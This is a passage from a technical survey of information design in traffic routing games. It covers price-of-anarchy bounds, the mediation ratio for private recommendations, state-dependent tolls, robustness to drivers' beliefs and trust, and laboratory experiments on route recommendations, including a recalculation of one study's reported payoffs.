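Let $C^{\text{eq}}(\theta)$ be the equilibrium cost in state $\theta$ under full information and $C^*(\theta)$ the optimal cost in that state. For affine latencies, the known bound applies in every state, so it also applies on average:

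$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,C^{\text{eq}}(\theta)\le\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\tfrac43\,C^*(\theta)=\tfrac43\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,C^*(\theta).$$

*The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) applies this argument to any game with non-negative costs, replacing 4/3 with the highest price of anarchy among the states. For degree-4 polynomial latencies, this is about 2.15.

Full information can reach the bound even when giving drivers no information would produce the optimum. Ferguson and colleagues give an example equivalent to Pigou's two roads, except that drivers do not know which is which. One road takes as long as the amount of traffic on it, and the other always takes 1. Without information, drivers split evenly and average 3/4, which is optimal. If a public message leads them to assign probability $q$ to road 1 being the congestible one, a share $q$ of them takes road 1 and the average trip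 takes $1-q+q^2$. Any informative message therefore lengthens the average trip, and full information raises it to 1.

The guarantee also assumes that somebody already knows the state. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (2024) studies repeated trips on one dependable road and several random ones, by drivers whose past observations differ. In that model, the price of anarchy can approach infinity whether the planner shares information or uses an existing method of hiding it.

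### Without information there is no bound

Suppose there are two roads, and an accident blocks one of them every day, each with probability 1/2. The open road takes $f$ and the blocked road takes $f+M$, where $f$ is the traffic on that road and $M\ge2$. At the optimum, everyone takes the open road and the trip takes 1. Drivers without information split evenly, so half of them are always on the blocked road. Their average travel time is

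$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12+M\Big)=\frac{1+M}{2}.$$

The ratio grows without limit as $M$ rises. The cause is missing information rather than selfishness, since a planner who did not know which road was open would also split the traffic evenly. If drivers knew, they would all take the open road, which is optimal.

The bound still fails when one road has a fixed travel time. In another example from Ferguson and colleagues, road 1 always takes 1. Road 2 takes no time on most days but $1/\varepsilon$ on a small share $\varepsilon$ of days, so it also takes about 1 on average. Uninformed drivers average about 1 whichever road they choose. Informed drivers use road 1 only on the days when road 2 is slow, so they average $\varepsilon$.

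Olivier Massicot and Cédric Langbort proved that the ratio is unbounded in *On the comparative performance of information provision policies in network routing games* (2018). Both examples need delays far longer than a normal trip. If each link's travel time in its best state is at least $1/\kappa$ of its average at the same flow, then the average total travel time under the social optimum is at least $1/\kappa$ of that under the blind optimum. With affine latencies, uninformed drivers' average total travel time is at most 4/3 of that under the blind optimum, so the ratio without information is at most $4\kappa/3$. For example, the bound is 8/3 if links never take less than half their average time.

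### How much better designed information can be

The best private policy never leads to a higher expected total travel time than full information, because recommending the routes that informed drivers would take is itself an obedient policy. Its ratio is therefore also at most 4/3 for affine latencies. This bound is tight, because recommendations change nothing when drivers already know the state, as in Pigou's original example, where the ratio is 4/3.

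By the same reasoning, with affine latencies, total travel time under full information is at most 4/3 of the optimum, so even the best recommendations cannot cut it by more than a quarter.

Nachbar and Xu compare full information, the best public signal, the best private signal and the best policy for drivers who commit in advance. They show that each can be better than the one before by the full price of anarchy. Their example for public and private signals has three roads. One always takes 1. Of the other two, one takes as long as its flow and the other always takes 2, and drivers do not know which is which. After any public message, the average trip takes 1. Now suppose that the planner privately tells a random half of the drivers which road is the good one:

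- The informed half take the good road, which then takes 1/2.
- The other half take the road that always takes 1, since each of the other two roads would take them 1.25 on average.

The average trip takes 3/4, which is optimal.

Commitment can make the same difference. Suppose there are two pairs of roads, and each day roadworks slow one pair, where both roads then take 3. In the other pair, one road takes as long as its flow and the other always takes 1. At the optimum, half of the drivers use each road in the good pair. But a driver sent to the road that takes 1 would rather switch to the other, so the best policy that drivers will obey averages 1. If drivers must commit before they see a recommendation, they accept the optimal policy, which averages 3/4, because any road they chose in advance would be in the slow pair half the time.

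Massicot compared the information policies in pairs and found that the worst-case ratio of their costs is always 1, the price of anarchy or infinity. The arguments and examples above give the ratios in the table, which are for affine latencies. Each entry is the largest possible ratio of the row policy's cost to the column policy's cost on the same network.

| | No information | Full information | Best public signal | Best private signal | Social optimum |
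|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Full information | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Best public signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Best private signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

A planner who can't design signals might choose either silence or full information, whichever has the lower cost. Nachbar and Xu ask whether this rule guarantees a factor below 4/3 relative to the best public signal. That would be surprising, because both costs are easy to compute and guaranteeing a factor below 4/3 is NP-hard.

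### The mediation ratio

The 4/3 bound for private recommendations is pessimistic because it includes networks with no uncertainty. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which drivers cannot tell the roads apart. The network has $m$ parallel roads. Drivers know the list of latencies but not which road has which, and every assignment is equally likely. In a second version, each road's latency is drawn independently from the same distribution.

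The mediation ratio is the cost of the best obedient policy divided by the cost of the social optimum, in the worst case over the possible latencies. It is the price of anarchy for designed information on this class of networks.

An introductory example has two roads, each of which independently has an accident with probability $p$. A road takes one hour if there has been an accident and $f$ hours if it is clear, where $f$ is the fraction of drivers who take it. At $p=1/2$, drivers without information average 45 minutes, while fully informed drivers average 52.5 minutes because they all take the clear road when only one is clear. An even split minimizes average travel time in every state, so an app should recommend a road to each driver at random.

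In general, let $z_i$ be the share of drivers that the planner sends to the road with latency $c_i$. A recommendation tells a driver something about the recommended road, but nothing that distinguishes the others from one another. The driver's only alternative is therefore to pick one of them at random. Vasserman and colleagues show that drivers obey exactly when

$$\sum_i z_i\,c_i(z_i)\le\frac1m\sum_i c_i(z_i).$$

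The left side is the average travel time of a trip under the policy, and the right side is the average travel time on a road chosen at random.

### Two roads with affine latencies

For two roads with affine latencies, the mediation ratio is 8/7. In the worst case, one road takes time $f$ when a share $f$ of drivers uses it, and the other always takes 1/2. If the planner sends a share $z$ to the first road, the obedience condition becomes $(z-\tfrac12)^2\le0$, so the planner can only split the traffic evenly, and the average trip takes 1/2. The optimum sends a quarter of drivers to the first road and reduces the average to 7/16, which gives the ratio of 8/7. Full information also produces the even split, so no information policy helps in this example.

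To see that no pair of affine roads is worse, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their slopes, and suppose road 1 carries a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the traffic at the optimum, with $\delta\ge0$. If this busier road is no slower than road 2, the optimum is obedient. Otherwise, let $g$ be the difference in travel time. The planner can choose between two obedient policies, the even split and the full-information equilibrium:

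1. The even split costs $(a_1+a_2)\,\delta^2$ more than the optimum, and the equilibrium costs $g^2/(a_1+a_2)$ more. The smaller of these is at most their geometric mean, $\delta g$.
2. Marginal costs are equal at the optimum, so $g=a_2(\tfrac12-\delta)-a_1(\tfrac12+\delta)$. This is at most $(a_1+a_2)(\tfrac12-\delta)$, so the equilibrium costs at most $(\tfrac12-\delta)\,g$ more than the optimum.
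3. Road 2 takes at least $a_2(\tfrac12-\delta)$, which is at least $g$. The optimal cost is therefore at least $g+(\tfrac12+\delta)\,g=(\tfrac32+\delta)\,g$.

The better of the two policies thus exceeds the optimal cost by at most a fraction

$$\frac{\min(\delta,\tfrac12-\delta)}{\tfrac32+\delta},$$

which is largest at $\delta=1/4$, where it equals 1/7.

### More roads and general latencies

Vasserman and colleagues give the mediation ratio for $m$ affine roads as $4m/(3m+1)$, although their conference paper proves the upper bound only for two roads. The ratio reaches this value when $m-1$ roads have a travel time equal to their flow and the remaining road always takes $1/m$. The obedience condition then requires the sum of $(z_i-1/m)^2$ over the congestible roads to be at most zero, so the planner again has to split the traffic evenly, which gives a total travel time of $1/m$. The optimum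 puts half as much traffic on each congestible road and has a total travel time of $(3m+1)/(4m^2)$.

| Number of roads | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m/(3m+1)$ | 1.143 | 1.200 | 1.250 | 1.290 | 1.329 |

The ratio is below 4/3 for any fixed number of roads $m$ but approaches 4/3 as $m$ grows. The same happens when the latencies are drawn independently. In that version, Vasserman and colleagues give each road a constant latency with probability $2\log(m)/m$ and a latency that rises with traffic otherwise. With 100 roads, the ratio is at least 1.29.

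For general latencies that never fall with traffic, the mediation ratio is exactly $m$. To see that it can be this high, suppose each of the $m$ roads takes no time if it carries less than $1/m$ of the traffic and takes 1 otherwise. The planner wants to put slightly less than $1/m$ on all roads but one, so that only about $1/m$ of drivers are delayed. But whenever only $k<m$ roads are slow, they carry more than $k/m$ of the traffic, so a driver would do better by picking a road at random than by obeying. The only obedient policy puts $1/m$ on every road, so everyone's trip takes 1.

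Vasserman and colleagues prove the upper bound by induction, but a more direct argument works for continuous latencies. In the optimal flow, let $c$ be the travel time on the slowest road that carries at least $1/m$ of the traffic. If the traffic on any slower roads is held fixed and the rest reaches equilibrium on the remaining roads, every remaining road in use has the same travel time $\lambda$, which is at most $c$.

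- **Cost:** the traffic that moved now costs at most $c$ in total. At the optimum, the road with travel time $c$ already cost at least $c/m$ by itself, so the total has risen by a factor of at most $m$.
- **Obedience:** each of the slower roads carries less than $1/m$ of the traffic, and all other traffic takes the shortest available time, $\lambda$. The average trip is therefore no longer than the average over roads, as the obedience condition requires.

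A bound of two for two roads is far better than an unlimited price of anarchy, but it depends heavily on the roads looking alike to drivers. If drivers know which road is which, the price of anarchy on Pigou's two roads is still 4/3, and in the version with latency $f^{\,p}$ it is still unbounded. Real drivers usually know which road is the motorway, so their situation lies between these cases. Vasserman and colleagues leave the case of general road networks open.

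### Combining signals with tolls

Public signals can raise social cost because drivers who learn the state still ignore the delay they cause to others. Ferguson and colleagues show that tolls can remove this risk if the planner adjusts them to the message. After message $m$, let $x$ be the flow that minimises expected social cost given the posterior. The toll on link $e$ is

$$\tau_e(m)=x_e\,E\big[\ell_e'(x_e,\theta)\mid m\big],$$

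which is the expected delay that one more driver causes to others on that link. These are the marginal-cost tolls of Beckmann and colleagues, calculated for the average latencies after the message. Social cost still counts only travel time, and not the tolls that drivers pay.

With these tolls, no public signal can raise the expected social cost. After each message, traffic settles at the flow with the lowest expected cost. For any fixed flow, that cost is linear in the posterior, so the minimum over flows is concave. Splitting the prior into several posteriors therefore cannot raise the average cost.

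Full information is then always the best public signal, and it produces the social optimum on any network. With the tolls but no information, the cost equals that of the blind optimum. In the running example at $x=0.8$, tolls alone reduce the cost from 2.4 to 2.395, and also telling drivers the state reduces it to 2.315.

The tolls must change with the message. In the example of Pigou's roads without signs, equal fixed tolls on both roads would not affect drivers' choices, and full information would still raise the average travel time from 3/4 to 1. If the planner instead charges 1/2 on whichever road is congestible, the average stays at 3/4.

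In another of their examples, tolls and public signals help only when used together. Road 1 takes $f_1+1$, and road 2 takes $f_2$ or $f_2+2$ with equal probability.

| Policy | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| No intervention, the best tolls alone or any public signal alone | 1.500 |
| Full information and a fixed toll of 0.5 on road 1 | 1.438 |
| Full information and tolls that depend on the state | 1.375 |
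| Private recommendations without tolls | 1.375 |

The last row follows from the earlier result that, on two roads with equal average free-flow times, drivers never gain by deviating from the optimal recommendations. Tolls are more useful where that result does not apply, such as on three roads affected by the same weather.

Ferguson and colleagues also bound the effect of any public signal on parallel roads with polynomial latencies, measured as a change in social cost rather than a ratio. Let $u$ be the distance between the list of average latency coefficients and the list of their lowest possible values. Without tolls, a signal can raise or lower the social cost by at most $\Theta u$. With the adjusted tolls, it can lower the cost by at most $\Xi u$ and cannot raise it. The factors $\Theta$ and $\Xi$ grow with the number of roads, the number of terms in the latencies and the range of the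 coefficients.

The bounds show that signals matter little when there is little uncertainty, but they are too loose to predict the size of the effect. In the running example at $x=0.8$, $u$ is 0.8 and $\Theta$ is 7.4, so the bound allows a change of 5.9 in a social cost of 2.4. Full information without tolls leaves the social cost unchanged. With tolls, the bound allows a saving of 4.5, but the actual saving is 0.08.

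The effects are also moderate in the numerical example with four roads and three states. Revealing the state reduces total travel time by 7.25%, and the best public signal reduces it by 8.67%. Adding tolls reduces it further, most when they depend on the message.

### Bounds that depend on the participation rate

*Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* proves that increasing the participation rate ν never raises the lowest achievable cost. The theorem does not bound how far that cost can be from the optimum, and there seems to be no published bound on the ratio of the two as a function of ν.

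Below full participation, no finite bound can depend on ν alone. In the example with two roads, exactly one road is blocked in each state. Nonparticipants cannot react to the state, so whichever road they choose, they face the delay $M$ half of the time. Their delays add at least $(1-\nu)M/2$ to the social cost, whatever the planner tells the participants, while the optimum stays at 1. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case ratio for affine latencies is infinite for every ν below 1, and it drops to 4/3 at ν = 1.

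Limiting how much the state can change travel times gives a finite bound. If no link ever takes less than $1/\kappa$ of its average time, the ratio is at most $4\kappa/3$ without information. Adding participants cannot make the best policy worse, so the same bound holds at every participation rate, but it is not known how quickly the worst case improves as ν rises. In the earlier example with five units of traffic, the ratio was only 1.054 without information and 1.020 once half of the drivers took part.

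## Whether drivers follow: wrong beliefs, tolerance, learning and experiments

The obedience inequality describes a very capable driver and a very reliable planner. It assumes that:

- all drivers share one prior, which matches how often each state really occurs;
- they know the planner's policy;
- they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond to any expected saving, however small;
- the planner keeps to the announced policy after seeing the state.

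Few commuters could meet this description, so it matters how far traffic departs from the plan when one of the assumptions fails.

### Beliefs that differ from the planner's

Hu and Ferguson keep the planner's prior $p$ but let each driver hold a different belief $\mu$ about the state. The driver's weighted loss from taking route $r$ instead of route $s$ is $L_{rs}(\mu)$, the left side of the obedience inequality with $\mu$ in place of $p$.

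A policy is robustly obedient with margin $\varepsilon$ if $L_{rs}(\mu)\le0$ for all routes $r$ and $s$ and for every belief within distance $\varepsilon$ of $p$. The largest such margin is the policy's robustness radius. If all drivers' beliefs lie within this radius of $p$, they all obey, even if their beliefs differ.

The loss is linear in $\mu$, so the planner only has to check the least favourable belief. If distance is Euclidean and $\varepsilon$ is too small to push any state's probability below zero, the condition is

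$$L_{rs}(p)+\varepsilon\,\lVert D_{rs}\rVert\le0,$$

where $D_{rs}$ lists the terms $\pi_r(\theta)[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)]$ for each state, minus their average over the states. A recommendation that saves a lot of time in one state and wastes a lot in another has a large $D_{rs}$, so it is more sensitive to what drivers believe.

In the running example at $x=0.8$, the optimal policy sends 65% of drivers to road 1 in the slow state and 25% in the fast state. Let $\mu$ now be the probability that a driver gives to the slow state before receiving a recommendation. The weighted loss for drivers sent to road 1 is $0.125-0.32\mu$, so they obey if $\mu$ is at least 0.39. Drivers sent to road 2 obey if $\mu$ is at most 0.78. The true probability is 0.5, so the policy tolerates an error of about 0.11. At $x=0.6$, the optimal policy tolerates no error in one direction, because drivers sent to road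 1 are already indifferent.

Recommending the Wardrop equilibrium for each state is safe whatever drivers believe, because no recommended route is then slower than any other in any state. Every term in $L_{rs}(\mu)$ is zero or negative, and so is the sum. Drivers don't need the right prior, Bayes' rule or even knowledge of the policy, as long as they expect others to obey. But this policy produces the same traffic as announcing the state. No policy that is safe under every belief can do better, since a driver might be certain of one state, and recommendations cannot improve on equilibrium when drivers know the state.

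The planner can also choose a margin between these two policies. Hu and Ferguson prove that the lowest achievable cost never falls as the margin grows, because a larger margin only removes policies from the planner's choice. The table shows the effect at $x=0.8$, with the margin measured as an error in the probability of the slow state. The last column shows the cost if the planner keeps the ordinary optimal policy and all drivers underestimate that probability by the full margin.

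| Error | Best policy with that margin | Ordinary policy, if drivers make the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.315 | 2.315 |
| 0.2 | 2.317 | 2.319 |
| 0.3 | 2.332 | 2.340 |
| 0.4 | 2.375 | 2.423 |
| 0.5 | 2.400 | 2.800 |

The margin is hardly worth having for moderate errors. Guarding against an error of 0.3 adds 0.017 to the cost every day and saves only 0.008 compared with the ordinary policy when drivers make that error. The ordinary policy still performs well because only some drivers disobey. When drivers underestimate the slow state by 0.3, about 23% of those sent to road 1 switch to road 2, which crowds it enough that the rest stay on road 1. Drivers with the same wrong belief and no information would have an average cost of 2.563.

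If the planner may not use certain splits, perhaps because a residential street has a traffic limit, the permitted splits may not include the equilibrium for each state, and there may then be no policy with the required margin. Hu and Ferguson simulate 100 random networks with five roads, five states and six permitted splits. Among the networks that have an obedient policy when no margin is required, the extra cost rises with the margin, and in some of them no policy meets the larger margins.

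They also give a simple formula for a guaranteed radius, but it is of little use because it requires the recommended road to be strictly faster than all others whenever anyone receives that recommendation. The planner therefore has to send everyone down the same road, and drivers would obey such a policy whatever they believed.

### Reading beliefs from traffic

The planner can try to learn drivers' beliefs instead of guarding against unknown ones. Verbree and Cherukuri (2021), in *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling*, study how a traffic information service can work out drivers' prior from the equilibrium flows that follow its public signals.

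The planner can sometimes infer drivers' beliefs from traffic flow without sending them any information. In the running example, uninformed drivers who give the slow state probability $\mu$ put $0.4+x(\mu-0.5)$ of the traffic on road 1. At $x=0.6$, a flow of 0.34 therefore implies a belief of 0.4.

In other networks, the planner has to send a signal to find out what drivers believe. In the Pigou-like network with possible roadworks on the highway, everyone takes the highway if they think the probability of roadworks is 1/3 or less, so a planner who sees an empty second road learns only that the belief is somewhere in that range. Suppose the planner broadcasts a warning on every day with roadworks and on a quarter of clear days. The warning multiplies the odds of roadworks by four. If a twelfth of drivers then take the second road, its travel time is 1/2, so drivers must think the probability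 of roadworks is 1/2 after the warning. That means their odds are 1 after the warning and were 1/4 before it, which corresponds to a prior of 0.2.

This calculation depends on drivers knowing how often the planner issues false warnings and updating their beliefs correctly. If they react too weakly to warnings, the planner will infer too low a prior. Inference is also harder when drivers' beliefs differ. In the running example without information, drivers above some cutoff belief take road 1 and the others take road 2, so a flow of 0.34 on road 1 shows that 34% of drivers have a belief above 0.4, but not what the average belief is.

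Drivers who update too weakly may also disobey, but a small shortfall often makes no difference. At $x=0.8$, a driver sent to road 1 should raise the probability of the slow state from 0.5 to 0.72. Road 1 looks faster at any probability above 0.625, so a driver who makes a little over half of the correct adjustment still obeys.

### Drivers who ignore small savings

A driver may not bother to change routes to save thirty seconds. In *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, Massicot and Langbort (2024) study public signals when drivers ignore time savings below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Traffic is then in equilibrium if no route in use is expected to take more than $\varepsilon$ longer than the fastest route.

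The paper bounds the extra travel time that this tolerance can cause. For parallel roads, let $\lambda$ be the travel time in the ordinary equilibrium. Total traffic is fixed, so at least one road used in that equilibrium has no more traffic under tolerance. That road takes at most $\lambda$, and no driver tolerates a road that takes more than $\varepsilon$ longer, so nobody's expected trip exceeds $\lambda+\varepsilon$.

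The bound does not determine the traffic, because many flows now count as equilibria. In the running example at $x=0.6$, silence and full information both give a cost of 2.4 with exact drivers. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cost is between 2.395 and 2.415 under silence, and between 2.375 and 2.435 when the planner announces the state. An announcement can now help or harm, depending on which tolerated flows occur.

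Tolerance helps if it makes drivers sluggish. Suppose they start each day from the split they would use without information, and switch roads only if that saves them more than $\varepsilon$. When the planner announces a slow day, drivers with $\varepsilon=0$ raise the flow on road 1 from 0.4 to 0.7, although 0.6 would be optimal. Drivers with $\varepsilon=0.1$ stop at 0.65. On fast days they stop at 0.15 instead of 0.1, while the optimum is 0.3. Their reluctance to move partly corrects the overreaction that made full information useless. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the average cost falls to 2.355, close to the optimum of 2.35. If tolerance grows further, drivers react too little, and from $\varepsilon=0.6$ nobody moves and the cost is 2.4 again.

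An announcement does harm if tolerant drivers end up on the wrong side of the equilibrium. If 75% take road 1 on slow days and only 5% on fast days, every driver's travel time is within 0.1 of the fastest road's, but the average cost is 2.435. Massicot and Langbort likewise give examples in which the best amount of disclosure rises with $\varepsilon$, others in which it follows no trend, and others in which disclosing more raises the cost.

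Tolerance is more clearly useful to a planner who sends private recommendations. In the running example at $x=0.4$, drivers sent to road 1 under the optimal policy expect to lose about 0.056 by obeying, on a trip of about 2.4. If they ignore differences of up to 2.5%, the planner can reach the optimum. The incentive to disobey was smaller in the earlier examples with three roads in the same weather and with the seven-link network.

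### How trust changes over repeated trips

Commuters can judge a navigation service by its record, without knowing its policy. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, summarise a model from their earlier work in which trust depends on past recommendations:

1. After each day's trips, drivers learn the state and the travel times on all roads.
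2. They compare the time on the recommended road with the time on the road they would otherwise have chosen. The model averages these differences over all drivers.
3. It then averages them over all past days. If recommended roads have been slower on average, a share of drivers proportional to that average ignores the next day's recommendations. If they have been faster, everyone follows.

Zhu and Savla proved that, if the policy is obedient, traffic approaches the recommended flows from any starting level of trust. In the running example, if drivers who ignore a recommendation take the other road, the split is less lopsided than the planner intended. The road recommended to more drivers is then less crowded than planned, and the other road is more crowded. This makes the recommendations look better than they would if everyone followed them, so distrust tends to decline.

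The rule is also easier to satisfy than the obedience condition. Under the optimal policy in the running example, the recommended road is faster than the other by an average of $0.01+x^2/4$ over all drivers. This is positive for every $x$, so the pooled record is good even below the threshold of 0.6, where drivers sent to road 1 would gain by switching. A driver who kept a separate record for road 1 would notice this, but an overall star rating would not show it. If real drivers rely on such ratings, the planner can use some policies that violate the obedience condition.

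Repetition also affects whether the planner keeps to the announced policy. At $x=0.4$, the best obedient policy sends 52.4% of drivers to road 1 on slow days, but once the planner knows the day is slow, sending 55% would reduce total travel time. The planner can gain by departing from the policy only where obedience limits it, because otherwise the policy is already optimal in every state. Drivers who track results by road could detect a lasting departure, though here the planner would gain only about 0.001 from one.

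*Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) models parallel roads on which drivers gradually adjust their route choices to the travel times a planner announces. It gives conditions on the announcements under which traffic settles at a free-flowing equilibrium, and measures their credibility by the gap between announced and actual times. Drivers can check that gap themselves, so a planner who wants to keep influencing traffic has reason to keep it small.

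### When the planner learns from drivers

The planner may not know a road's condition until somebody drives on it. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) studies a finite number of drivers who repeatedly choose between a safe road and a risky one whose condition can change. The planner may want someone to try the risky road even when it is probably slow. Meigs, Parise and colleagues find that this requires the planner to limit how many drivers use the road when it is probably fast.

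Suppose ten drivers each choose between a safe road and a risky road on each of two days. The safe road always takes 10 minutes. With $n$ drivers, the risky road takes $n$ minutes in good condition and $20+n$ in bad condition. The two conditions are equally likely, and the road stays in the same condition on both days. A driver who tries the risky road alone on the first day expects to take 11 minutes, one more than on the safe road.

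If the planner shares what this driver finds, at least nine drivers will take the risky road on the second day when it is good. The road then takes 9 or 10 minutes, so the driver who explored saves at most a minute, and only half of the time. That saving does not make up for the extra minute on the first day, so nobody explores.

Suppose instead that the planner tells the explorer and only four others to use the road when it is good. The road then takes 5 minutes. The explorer expects a total of $11+7.5=18.5$ minutes over the two days, compared with 20 for someone who refuses to explore and leaves the planner uninformed. The other drivers obey too. A driver sent to the safe road on the second day thinks the risky road is good with probability only 0.36, and expects it to take more than 15 minutes.

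The planner's secrecy thus preserves the reward that makes exploring worthwhile, in addition to reducing that day's congestion by stopping drivers from crowding onto a good road. The example depends on a finite number of drivers. In a continuum, the planner would learn just as much without any one driver, so a driver who refused to explore would lose nothing on the second day.

### An experiment on recommendations and ratings

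Zhu and Savla tested their trust model with undergraduates at the University of Southern California in 2022. They recruited 34 participants and analysed data from 33, each of whom made 100 choices among three routes. In every round, the computer showed the forecast travel times in each of five possible states, a recommended route and a rating out of 5 from earlier rounds. After choosing, the participant saw the actual travel times and rated the recommendation.

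Participants came to the laboratory one at a time, and a computer simulated the other drivers. In the simulation, the share of drivers who followed recommendations was proportional to the rating, and the rest deviated as previous participants had. The recommendation policy was the best obedient one, with a social cost about 13% below that of the equilibrium without recommendations.

Participants followed about 87% of recommendations. The rating started at 2.5 in each session and reached about 4.67 by the end of the last one. The rating predicted how often people followed, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 after the researchers dropped a range of ratings with too few observations.

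These figures are weaker evidence of obedience than they look. The researchers had told participants to follow recommendations in proportion to the displayed rating, so the close relationship between ratings and obedience partly reflects that instruction. Participants also received a $10 attendance fee plus up to $10 for choosing as earlier participants had, rather than for short trips. The slider for ratings started at 5, and only nine people moved it away from 5 in more than half of their rounds.

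The link between experience and trust, which the theory depends on, was less clear. In the full data, Zhu and Savla found no good fit between the rating and past regret (the average time lost compared with the fastest route). They found a moderate fit ($R^2 = 0.62$) after excluding about half of the observations. In the survey afterwards, 21 of the 33 participants said they followed the recommendation whenever the rating was above some level, on average about 4.2. The experiment also cannot show whether recommendations reduce total travel time, because one person's choices did not affect the simulated traffic in that round.

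### An experiment comparing recommendations with a tax

*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants did affect one another's payoffs. Lu adapted Das and colleagues' network with an uncertain highway for groups of five, and presented the routes as two boxes to avoid associations with driving. Box A pays 30 points in the good state and 10 in the equally likely bad state. Box B pays $30-5X$ points, where $X$ is the number of people who choose it. The group's total payoff is highest if nobody chooses B in the good state and two people do in the bad state.

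The 170 participants came from a pool of students at Georgia State University. They played ten rounds without an intervention and then ten with one, in new random groups each round. For 85 of them, the intervention was a tax of 5 points on box B. The other 85 received private recommendations. In the good state, the computer recommended A to everyone. In the bad state, it recommended B to two people and A to three.

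These recommendations are obedient. Someone told to choose B knows that the state is bad and expects 20 points instead of 10. Someone told to choose A gives the good state a probability of 0.625, so A is worth 22.5 points on average. If everyone else obeys, switching to B would yield 25 points in the good state and 15 in the bad one, an average of 21.25, so this person gains only 1.25 points by obeying.

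Participants followed 74.7% of recommendations (73.1% of those for A and 81.2% of those for B). Lu concludes that recommendations backfired, because an average of 2.49 people chose B in the bad state. Lu also reports that the average total payoff fell from 92.8 to 87.3 points. The tax raised it from 93.0 to 95.7.

The reported fall does not match Lu's data on choices. The total payoff is $150-5X^2$ in the good state and $50+20X-5X^2$ in the bad state, so the average total payoff can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations of $X$. The last column below shows this average, weighting the two states equally and treating the tax as a transfer rather than a loss.

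| | Average number choosing B, good state | Average number choosing B, bad state | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 1.90 | 1.73 | 95.2 |
| With recommendations | 1.28 | 2.49 | 100.6 |
| Before the tax | 1.85 | 2.00 | 95.9 |
| With the tax | 1.33 | 1.38 | 100.8 |
| Optimum | 0 | 2 | 110 |

On these numbers, recommendations and the tax worked about equally well, each achieving roughly a third of the possible gain. Most of the improvement came from fewer people choosing B in the good state. In the bad state, the number choosing B rose from 1.73 to 2.49, which overshot the target but hardly changed the total payoff.

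Lu explains the disobedience as strategic gambling, in which people told to choose A enter B hoping that others will stay away. But given how the others actually behaved, entering B after a recommendation for A earned about 17.7 points on average, compared with 22.5 for obeying. Nearly a fifth of those told to choose B also disobeyed, although they could be sure that the state was bad and gave up about 7 points by choosing A. Mistakes or confusion explain this pattern at least as well as strategic gambling does.

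The paper contradicts itself on whether participants saw the state before choosing. In the early rounds, almost the same number of people chose B in both states, as would be expected if they could not see it. The tables also list twice as many observations for those rounds as 170 people could have produced in ten rounds each.

### From the laboratory to the road

Both experiments gave people better feedback than most drivers get. After each round, participants could see how the alternatives would have turned out, whereas a driver usually knows only how long their own route took. An app could show the other travel times, but drivers would then have to trust the app's own numbers to judge its recommendations. On the other hand, commuters make the same trip hundreds of times, and a group of five exaggerates the effect of one person's choice. In Lu's game, each person who enters box B cuts its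 payoff by 5 points for everyone in it.

The laboratory results suggest that a planner should expect a substantial minority of drivers to ignore recommendations, even obedient recommendations. This is not very damaging in the running example. If each driver at $x=0.6$ follows the recommendation with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the other road, the flow on road 1 is 0.55 in the slow state and 0.40 in the fast state, and the average cost is about 2.36. Recommendations then still achieve three quarters of the possible saving, and they achieve 93% of it when compliance is 87%.

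A planner who knows the compliance rate can do better by exaggerating the recommendations. At 75% compliance, recommending road 1 to 70% of drivers in the slow state and 10% in the fast state produces the optimal flows of 0.6 and 0.3. These recommendations also give drivers a stronger reason to follow them, because they are more informative about the state. However, the correction works only if the compliance rate is stable. In Lu's experiment, the number of people choosing box B in the bad state rose by about 0.1 per round once recommendations began, although this trend is uncertain because there were only three sessions.

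## Competing navigation services and coordinated fleets

So far, this report has considered a single planner who advises drivers and aims to minimise everyone's travel time. In practice, several companies run navigation services on the same roads, and each cares mainly about its own users. Cianfanelli and colleagues left competition between information providers as a question for future work, and other papers answer parts of it.

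Two things keep such a service from producing the social optimum. It counts only its own users' delay, so it puts too many of them on roads where they slow down other people. Its users must also be willing to follow its recommendations, and their willingness depends partly on the traffic that rival services produce.

### Counting only one's own users

Suppose first that drivers go wherever their service sends them. On Pigou's two roads, let service $i$ have a share $s_i$ of the drivers and send an amount $x_i$ down road 2. Its users' total travel time is $x_if_2+(s_i-x_i)$. Moving more of its users onto road 2 changes this total at the rate $f_2+x_i-1$, while the social cost changes at the rate $2f_2-1$. To minimize its users' total travel time, the service chooses $x_i=1-f_2$, or sends all its users down road 2 if $s_i<1-f_2$. With $K$ equal services, $f_2=K/(K+1)$.

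In the running example, services that see the state make the same kind of error. The table shows the average travel time with $x=0.8$.

| Equal services | Pigou's roads | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 2.315 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 2.324 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 2.346 |
| 8 | 0.901 | 2.366 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 2.400 |

A single service produces the optimum, and very many services produce the same traffic as fully informed drivers. In the running example, the obedience condition holds in every row, so drivers would follow all these recommendations voluntarily, but on Pigou's roads, drivers sent to road 1 would rather switch.

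Roman and Turrini (2023), in *Fighting for Routes*, avoid this problem by letting each planner decide which routes its drivers know, since a driver who knows only one route cannot disobey. Roman and Turrini find that the outcome on Pigou's roads also depends on the planners' shares. If one planner has 20% of drivers and the other 80%, the small planner sends all its drivers to road 2 and the large one sends half of its drivers there. The small planner's drivers average 0.6 and the large planner's 0.8, for an overall average of 0.76.

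Drivers would then rather belong to the small planner. Roman and Turrini show that if drivers can choose, they switch until the planners have equal shares, and that equal shares give the worst total travel time. With two planners, every driver's travel time then averages 0.778.

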